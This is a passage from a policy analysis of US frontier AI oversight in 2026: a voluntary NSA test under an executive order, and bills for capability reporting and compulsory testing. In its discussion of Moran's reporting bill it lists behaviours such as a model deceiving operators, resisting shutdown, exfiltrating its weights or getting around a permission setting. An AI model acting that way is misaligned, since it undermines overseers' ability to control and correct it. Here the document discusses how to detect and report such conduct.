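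Agreements are also quicker to make and change. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. Trump's order gave American agencies 60 days to design a test and a framework for access, and they could revise either without going to Congress. But a president can also cancel such arrangements quickly. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

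A third argument is that licensing would reduce competition. If every new model needed a licence, a large company could spread the cost of lawyers and testing over billions of dollars in sales, while a new one might run out of money waiting for approval. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports a related argument from people who would regulate only the uses of AI, who say developers need freedom to experiment without licences and "thickets of technical standards". The paper itself favours rules for large developers as companies.

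The competition argument is weaker against a law that covers only the most expensive training runs, since few small companies could afford such a run. A voluntary scheme can also favour established firms. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the administration's framework, and smaller competitors may not have had that chance.

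Finally, some of the government's expertise is secret. The NSA knows which foreign groups are looking for new hacking tools and which American systems are exposed, and it can discuss this with a developer's cleared staff more easily than write it into a public rule. A secret test is also harder for developers to train their models on.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, has suggested giving developers a stronger reason to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that apply. Certified developers would be protected from civil lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, so people harmed by that misuse would lose a possible claim against the developer. Order 14409 offers no legal benefit of this kind.

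### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order requires several agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

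A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. A developer that wanted to give the government the full 30 days, and then give banks and software makers a month's head start, would have to give officials access about two months before the public launch.

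The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The order is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that may need help getting such tools. The order gives no criteria for choosing among them and does not specify what officials should do if they find something alarming during the 30 days.

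The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section and does not affect any powers the government has under other laws, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic ten days later.

The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

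### How the order became voluntary

An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made government vetting mandatory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the planned order in the spring. By May the draft made vetting voluntary and allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, though some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns. He signed the 30-day version in private on 2 June. The Washington lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found only one other notable difference. In the signed version, the national standards agency is consulted through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly.

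BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. In his view, Sacks won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document. The government still decides which models count and helps choose who gets them early, and companies still fear that the voluntary system will become mandatory.

### What officials and companies have agreed since

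CAISI's agreements with developers predate the order. The first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave the government access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these early agreements did not provide for publishing test results or include every frontier developer. CAISI signed agreements with three companies in May 2026.

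The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents. The test and its thresholds are classified. Constantin reported that the framework itself is unclassified, but the White House had still not published it on 13 October. That day, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for access to their models.

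On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses these controls, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and ensures that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

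All four of these checks take place inside the developer or under a contract with its auditor. They could improve the developer's knowledge of its models, but they do not require it to send the government a capability report. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), expect that voluntary promises like these could have some legal effect by shaping what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

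The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It will be possible to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but harder to tell whether the auditor saw anything important.

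Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. On 4 October he named Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Clayton was still in charge in early December.

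Ferguson is a vice chair of the group, whose tasks include considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. The FTC is investigating several of these companies. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to deal with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The administration's approach therefore combines voluntary testing before release with ordinary law enforcement if something goes wrong.

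### The encryption warnings of December 2026

A recent case gives some support to voluntary cooperation. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by OpenAI, the companies said they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

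Three days earlier, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption.

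Two competitors had given the government sensitive findings from models that no customer had used. No federal law required them to, and officials had time to prepare guidance before the announcement. Advocates of voluntary cooperation say this is what will happen. But "promptly" is the companies' own word, and the case cannot show how often developers withhold discoveries, because outsiders would not hear about those.

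The public warnings went badly. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on a type of encryption built for the quantum era. When the agencies warned two days later about encryption already in use, it was unclear whether they meant the same discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. A US official eventually had to explain that people did not need to hoard food. The companies and the government had cooperated on what to disclose, but they had not explained it clearly to the public. They would not need a new law to agree on a procedure for doing that.

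### Making society harder to harm

The NSA's remedy was to replace the encryption. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so restricting the models would not have removed them, and another model or a person might still find them. This reasoning is close to the view that governments should focus on making society harder to harm instead of deciding who may build or release a model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They also doubt that a developer can build a model that refuses all harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the user is selling something or trying to steal a password. Email filters and the recipient's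 security have a better chance of stopping the theft.

In their view, attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce and leave society unprepared if they fail. They prefer measures that help no matter which company builds the next model, such as giving defenders better tools and training more government staff. The part of Order 14409 on federal networks and the security of hospitals and utilities fits this approach.

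Narayanan and Kapoor still support some legal duties, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and compulsory reporting of harmful events. A person could therefore accept their case against licensing and also want a reporting law.

The main difficulty is that defenses take a long time to put in place. In a separate order in June 2026, Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Software makers can at least send out fixes over the internet, but protection against an engineered disease might require new vaccines, better ventilation and stockpiles of equipment. A government that relied on such measures would need to start long before a model could help someone make such a disease.

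### Objections to the voluntary approach

Under the order, the NSA sets the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. Publishing the test would solve that problem, but it could let developers train for it and show attackers which abilities matter. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already do secure work for the government and do not depend on the developers for money. Their checks would take extra time but would meet the need for secrecy fairly well. The White House has also withheld an unclassified framework, which the need for secrecy does not explain.

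Others worry that officials will favour some companies over others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing trusted partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It had sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives a hypothetical example in which the Republican National Committee gets early access to a model before an election and its Democratic counterpart does not.

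Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that a licensing office would give hostile officials even more power, since it could stop a release altogether. The Center answers that Congress could limit this power by requiring disclosure and allowing companies to challenge decisions in court. Order 14409 offers little such protection. It creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital or company left off the list of partners could not sue under it. Public criteria for choosing partners, which the Federation also recommends, would reduce the risk of favouritism without a new law.

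The order's test also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, and the September accord requires companies to monitor both. The government can therefore learn about these risks, but only through a different office and under different terms.

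The simplest objection to a voluntary system is that companies can refuse to join, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers do. They have reasons to refuse. Officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and hackers could target the government systems that hold the answers. Developers also have reasons to join. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the newsletter writer hightechir notes that a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, and cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that American developers will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". If that is their reason, their cooperation depends partly on the threat of mandatory rules.

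The Center for American Progress argues that the system is already compulsory in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the government restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because officials had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general launch. The 12-day delay was short and OpenAI was open about the reason for it, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement does not show what developers do when they have no sanctions to fear. Nor do the encryption disclosures, which the two companies made public less than six months after those restrictions.

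## The case for compulsory reporting of dangerous capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell the US government about the weaknesses they had found in encryption. Supporters of compulsory reporting would make this a legal duty with a deadline, while leaving developers free to release their models.

The developer is the first to know that its model has a dangerous capability, and others may soon get the same capability by theft or by building a comparable model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched the hacking ability of an American model released four months earlier. Software makers and health agencies could use those months to prepare, but only if someone told them about the capability.

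*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) explains that defenders can get ahead as long as attackers either do not know that a dangerous capability exists or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Attackers learn about the capability from a public announcement, and can gain access to it through a theft or a competitor's release. An early private report lets defenders start work before either happens.

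Incident reports usually come too late to prevent the most serious incidents. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommend reporting capabilities for that purpose, though they also see value in incident reports. They stress that their plan places no restrictions on how companies operate. If officials overestimate a danger, a reporting law wastes some staff time, whereas blocking the release deprives the developer of a product and its customers of the use of it.

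Companies already report some findings voluntarily, but supporters of a law give three reasons to make reporting compulsory. First, a developer that discloses a problem risks bad publicity, so it may hold back unless it knows its competitors must disclose theirs too. Second, Congress can offer protections that an agency cannot promise in an agreement, such as a rule that no court in the country may admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Third, a law would cover developers that have never signed an agreement.

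Reports could also inform later laws. O'Brien and colleagues cite Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who said in 2024 that he could not legislate on a general fear of frontier models and needed to know what specific harm he was trying to stop.

### What to report, and to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which developers send different information to different recipients. Lead author Noam Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were employees, so the proposal partly reflects what people inside a developer thought was workable.

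Developers would tell only the government how they build and use their models, including the design of current and planned training runs, the data and computing power behind them, and the tasks customers use the models for. The government, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, including test results, accidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. They would also learn about safeguards, security standards and the screening of staff and customers.

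The appendices give examples. For hacking, a developer would report evidence that a model can find software flaws, turn them into working attacks, write malicious software or copy itself. For biology, it would report whether the model can explain how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and how much it improves on methods that don't use AI. Only the government would get the list of biological papers and datasets used in training.

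Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A new method for making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure that other developers should learn about and a commercial advantage that its inventor would rather keep private. They do not settle which rule should apply. They also leave open whether a developer should report at a fixed time, such as some weeks before release, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability. A fixed date is easier to enforce, but it could leave officials unaware of a model that a company is already using internally.

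The proposal includes several protections to make companies willing to report:

- Other developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, and they would never see details of how a competitor trained its model.
- The government could remove a company's name before passing a report to competitors or outside experts, although readers might guess it from the tests described.
- In a voluntary system, companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.
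- In a compulsory system, the law could shield companies from liability arising from their reports and punish false or careless reporting. Approved auditors could help to detect it.

Officials would need secure computers, staff who understand the reports, legal authority to respond and enough independence to do so impartially. Kolt and colleagues warn that governments would need considerable time and talent to build this capacity. They also suggest that specialist agencies, such as a cybersecurity agency for cyber reports, might be better recipients than a single office.

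### A clearinghouse modelled on software security

O'Brien and colleagues prefer a single office. They based their design on interviews with 66 experts and on how security researchers disclose software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, often through a coordinator, and waits to publish until the maker has had time to fix it. Customers can then install the fix around when attackers learn of the flaw.

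The proposal for AI has three roles. "Finders" discover a capability. They may be the developer's own staff, contractors, government testers or independent researchers. A coordinator, ideally in government, receives their evidence, judges how urgent it is and decides who needs to see it. "Defenders" then act on it. They include government agencies, the developer, and companies such as cloud providers and manufacturers of synthetic DNA.

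In one hypothetical example, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA repeats the test, confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security and restricts access to the model. Over the following months, it and federal agencies use the model to find flaws in power grids and other systems, and the operators repair them. A year later, a hostile country builds an equally capable model and attacks, with little effect.

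This example is favourable to the proposal because the same capability helps both defence and attack, and the defenders get a full year. The biological example is harder. Academic researchers find that a tool for designing biological molecules can be adapted to produce plausible designs for viruses. They tell the developer, which has to inform the coordinator. A government laboratory confirms the finding, but others may publish a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Manufacturers of synthetic DNA usually screen orders by comparing them with known pathogens, and this tool's designs are different enough to pass. Agencies and manufacturers therefore have to develop a new screening method, while health agencies look for vaccines.

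The coordinator would need an agreed way to sort reports. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a system that CISA uses for software flaws, which assigns each flaw an action, such as "track" or "act", based on how easily attackers can exploit it and how much it could harm the public. A numerical score would be less useful to an official who has to decide quickly what to do.

The office would cost an estimated $8 million a year, with $6 million paying for 15 staff and most of the rest for secure computer systems. It would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, at a cost of $8,000 to $80,000 each. The total is not far below CAISI's entire budget, and it excludes the cost of responding to the reports, which would fall on other agencies.

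The United States had part of such a system at the time. Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to send test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. O'Brien and colleagues thought the requirement's legal basis was weak, because it relied on a power that officials had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. They also thought the bureau was poorly placed to pass reports to other agencies. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might cancel the requirement, and Trump did so when he revoked the order. Both papers called for Congress to put the reporting duty into law.

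### Representative Moran's bill

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The bill covers capabilities as well as incidents.

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to set thresholds for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The thresholds could be based on capability or on something else, such as training compute. Kraprayoon and colleagues had proposed 10^26 FLOP, with a power to raise or lower it. Under a capability threshold, a developer that had not tested its model might not know that the law applied to it.

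Developers of covered models would have to report seven kinds of activity:

- behaviour suggesting that the model is trying to escape human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have
- theft of the model's weights, a credible attempt to steal them, or signs that the model is trying to transfer them without permission
- capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or critical infrastructure
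- evidence that the model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research in ways that could have serious consequences
- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons otherwise beyond their reach
- near misses, meaning cases in which one of the above was likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it
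- anything else related to serious harm that the Secretary adds by regulation

Some of these definitions are narrower than they look. Read strictly, "when unprompted" excludes a model that automates research because an engineer asked it to, which is how developers normally use models. A near miss does not count if the developer's own safeguards stopped it. The developer would have to report a case in which a user extracted instructions for growing a pathogen but lacked the skill to follow them, though not one in which a filter blocked the answer. This spares developers from reporting every blocked request, but officials would not learn how often only the filters prevented harm.

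The developer must report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity has occurred. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Commerce must set a shorter deadline for any imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with the 72-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents in a 2022 law on critical infrastructure. Developers may need longer to confirm what a model can do than to notice that someone has broken into a network.

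Commerce would then notify the four party leaders in the two chambers of Congress and six committee chairs. It would have 48 hours to do so if a report presented an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The bill also sets a 30-day deadline, apparently for all other reports, but its cross-reference points to the paragraph on supplementary reports, an error Congress would need to correct. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which carries Moran's announcement, describes the 48-hour rule as covering any evidence that a model can improve itself, which is broader than the bill's text.

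A developer's report could not be used as evidence against it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no level of government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The report would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But agencies could use it to respond to or prevent a risk to the public, Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could still sue or prosecute the developer using information obtained independently.

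A developer that broke the law could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Reporting a month late could therefore cost up to $60 million. Commerce could demand records, summon witnesses and ask the Attorney General to go to court, but it would gain no power to block a release.

Moran's bill creates much of the reporting channel that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Commerce could share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, but the bill does not specify who is responsible for responding to each kind of threat. It provides no money and does not protect employees who report what their company has concealed.

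### The proposals of autumn 2026

By late autumn, most proposals in Congress combined reporting with stronger controls. The main alternative in the House was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with original co-sponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte said the bill's aims included "timely reporting of serious safety incidents" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to expand this reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

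Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-part framework on 7 October. It is an outline without legislative text. The table uses descriptions from Ripon Advance, Lau and colleagues, MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

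| Proposal | What developers would have to report | Outside testing or audits |
|---|---|---|
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to escape control, theft of weights, near misses | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Serious safety incidents | Independent audits |
| Trahan's reworked version | More safety incidents, and information about AI systems that help build new models | Independent audits, extended to systems that help build new models |
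| Cantwell's framework | Dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards, loss of control over AI agents, unsafe self-improvement | Testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release |

It is unclear whether Cantwell's framework would require developers to report a dangerous capability that had not been involved in an incident. Crowell & Moring say developers would have to report dangerous cyber capabilities. According to MeriTalk, developers would report "incidents involving" such capabilities and separately disclose material safety and security risks. If a report required an incident, the framework might not cover a case like Mythos Preview unless the model's abilities counted as a material risk.

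Cantwell would also protect employees from retaliation for reporting safety concerns, and would share information about serious incidents with allies, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. IANS describes her safety standards as enforceable. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes her plan to have NIST write the standards because the agency's guidance is usually voluntary. The two accounts differ on how much legal force the standards would have, and only a bill would show which is right.

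Other proposals cover narrower kinds of reporting. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, wants developers to report breaches, as part of a plan that would also ban superintelligence. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, has a bill to help people report flaws in AI systems voluntarily. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes both proposals.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, but they would need Republican votes to override a veto. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). He might find a reporting bill easier to accept if it had no licensing power, and Moran's bill has a Republican sponsor. In November, Moran became a co-chair of a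 new cross-party House caucus on AI safety.

### Would a duty to report discourage testing?

The main objection is that a company can avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it. Kolt and colleagues, who favour reporting, acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of finding something dangerous. A finding is worth $15 million to the company because it can fix the problem before release and avoid lawsuits or lost customers. The company's expected gain from testing is:

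expected gain = p × (V − R) − C

Here p is the chance of finding a danger, V is the value of the finding to the company, R is the cost of having to report it, and C is the cost of the test. With no duty to report, R is zero and the expected gain is 0.1 × $15 million − $1 million, or $0.5 million, so the company runs the test.

Now suppose reporting a finding costs the company $8 million in legal fees, delay, bad publicity and greater exposure to lawsuits. The expected gain becomes 0.1 × ($15 million − $8 million) − $1 million, an expected loss of $0.3 million. A company that considered only its own finances would skip the test, and neither it nor the government would learn of any danger.

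Legal protection can make testing worthwhile again. If it cuts the cost of reporting to $2 million, the expected gain from testing is 0.1 × $13 million − $1 million, or $0.3 million. With these numbers, the company tests whenever reporting costs less than $5 million.

The protections in Moran's bill might not reduce the cost that far. They would keep a report out of court, but agencies could still act on it to prevent a risk to the public. After the government used export controls against Anthropic in June, a developer might worry more about such action than about a lawsuit. If protection cut the cost only from $8 million to $6 million, the test would still lose $0.1 million on average. Stronger protection would require officials to promise not to act on some warnings, which would defeat the purpose of collecting them.

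The objection matters most for tests that a company considers only just worthwhile. If the finding were worth $20 million instead of $15 million, the company would test even at a reporting cost of $8 million, with an expected gain of $0.2 million. Developers also test for reasons outside this calculation, including their own safety policies and the demands of large customers. The example shows that a reporting duty can discourage testing, but not how often it would.

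Moran's bill may reduce the problem for tests of whether a model resists human control. Developers need not report such behaviour if it appears only because an evaluation was designed to provoke it, the model is not in normal use, and the result does not indicate how the model would behave in normal use. Developers can therefore run demanding tests without reporting every failure. But the developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour would carry over to normal use, and it has an interest in concluding that the behaviour would not.

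A duty to test would address the problem more directly. In the example, the company loses $300,000 by testing, so it would comply if it expected the penalty for not testing to cost more than that. But it could still choose a weak test. Suppose a quick check cost $100,000 and had a 1 per cent chance of finding a danger. If reporting a danger cost $8 million, the company would lose $30,000 on average with the quick check and $300,000 with the proper test. It would prefer the quick check, which would miss nine of every ten dangers the proper test would find.

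Lawmakers who require testing therefore have to decide what counts as an adequate test and who checks it. Moran's bill specifies neither. It applies to what a developer "knows, or reasonably believes", so a developer that never looked for dangerous capabilities might have nothing to report. Congress could extend the duty to what a careful developer should have known. Some developers that deliberately avoided looking could then face penalties, but Commerce would have to prove what a proper test would have found.

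Companies also have less reason to avoid testing if other people can report dangerous capabilities. A company that skips a test may still face questions if an employee, contractor or outside researcher finds the capability. O'Brien and colleagues propose letting all of these people report to the coordinator and protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. But outside researchers can usually examine a model only after release, so their work cannot replace early testing by the developer.

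### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Developers also object that a report could reveal valuable methods to competitors. Kolt and colleagues would have the government receive descriptions of a model's architecture, data and training techniques, but O'Brien and colleagues would leave these out of capability reports because thieves could use them to build competing systems. Officials deciding whether to warn hospitals about a new kind of attack need to know what the model can do and who has access to it, but seldom how the developer trained it. The training method becomes more relevant if they want to predict whether other models will soon have the same capability, and they could ask for it separately.

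Moran's bill preserves trade-secret protection for anything in a report. That protection would help a company in court, but it could not make the company's methods secret again if they leaked from a government office.

The constitutional objection is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. American courts more readily accept rules that require businesses to disclose facts about their products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in lawyers' advertisements. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the requirement probably forced the companies to express opinions on controversial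 subjects.

A test result looks more like a fact about a product than an opinion on a public controversy, and Moran's bill would keep reports confidential instead of making companies publish them. The objection is stronger when a developer has to judge whether a capability "could pose serious risks" to the country, since experts disagree about those risks. Congress could reduce the legal risk by asking companies mainly for test results and the conditions of the tests, and letting officials judge how serious the results are.

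### A target for thieves

A government office that collected reports of dangerous capabilities would attract spies and criminals. A report might list unpatched software flaws, or the questions that led a model to give useful advice about a pathogen. Even without such details, it could show a hostile government which company to steal from.

O'Brien and colleagues would give the coordinator only the information it needs to judge urgency and choose a recipient. For a model that finds software flaws, the first report could give the number and type of flaws and the products affected, without instructions for exploiting them. Each product's maker would receive the technical details directly. Kolt and colleagues would also let developers send the most sensitive findings to only some of the participating government bodies.

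Moran's bill would require more detail in reports, including any known "system vulnerability" where applicable, and Commerce could share the reports with other agencies. The Secretary would have 180 days to set up procedures to protect this information, but notifying ten congressional leaders would increase the number of people who might leak it. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving Congress a summary and keeping the technical material in a separate, more secure system.

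Information about a dangerous capability is already at risk inside the company, along with the model itself. A thief would gain more from the model's weights, which provide the capability, than from a carefully limited report, which only describes it. Reporting still gives attackers another target, so its security benefit depends on defenders using the warning.

### Vague triggers and trivial reports

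Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Words such as "materially" and "serious" leave room for disagreement. One company might treat a capability as highly dangerous if it could lead to ten expected deaths, while another might set the threshold at 1,000. Vague definitions could lead developers to stay silent if they are unsure whether a report would qualify for legal protection, or to report everything if they fear a fine for staying silent.

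Commerce could replace the vague words with test results, for example by requiring a report whenever a model completed a particular simulated attack in at least one of ten attempts. Such a rule would be easy to follow, but a capable model might fail all ten by chance, and developers could choose test conditions that kept its score low. The rule would also need frequent revision as models and tests changed. Combining a specific list with a general duty to report anything comparably serious would make the rule harder to evade, but would leave some uncertainty about what to report.

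Staff can miss important reports if they receive too many. O'Brien and colleagues cite the American CyberTipline, which has struggled to manage the reports of child sexual abuse material it receives from technology companies. The researchers expect far fewer reports of AI capabilities because most would come from 5 to 10 developers. If ten companies tested their models four times a year in six areas of risk and reported every result, the office would receive 240 reports a year, well within its planned capacity. Standard forms and priority for known testers would help staff deal with less reliable reports from the public.

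Moran's bill could produce many more reports, mainly because of its category for models that evade control. This category covers cases of any severity, while those for cyber and biological capabilities apply only where there could be a serious risk. A coding agent that got around a permission setting to finish a harmless task would seem to qualify, and this could happen often if the agent had millions of users. Commerce could let developers combine minor cases into a monthly summary, although the bill's seven-day deadline has no exception for this. Congress could instead limit the category to cases that could pose a serious risk, but a run of minor cases can be the earliest sign that a model is becoming harder to control.

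## The case for compulsory testing and a power to block release

Under a reporting law, officials learn only what the developer found. Supporters of compulsory testing want someone else to examine the model as well, and they want an authority that can act on the result. Without that authority, a company could release a model even after a tester found that it can attack power grids.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat in the House, wants officials to be "actually looking at these models before they're deployed", MeriTalk reported in November 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, all of which have binding safety rules, according to Quartz. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it has shown regulators that the drug is safe and effective, but most of the proposals in Washington would let a developer release a model unless officials or a judge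 found a reason to stop it.

### The proposals

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

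The duties in Obernolte and Trahan's House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), increase with the size of the company:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would publish a report on each new model. It would also have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as theft of the weights or loss of control of the model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework, and regularly send Commerce a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.
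- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict any covered model in an emergency.

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

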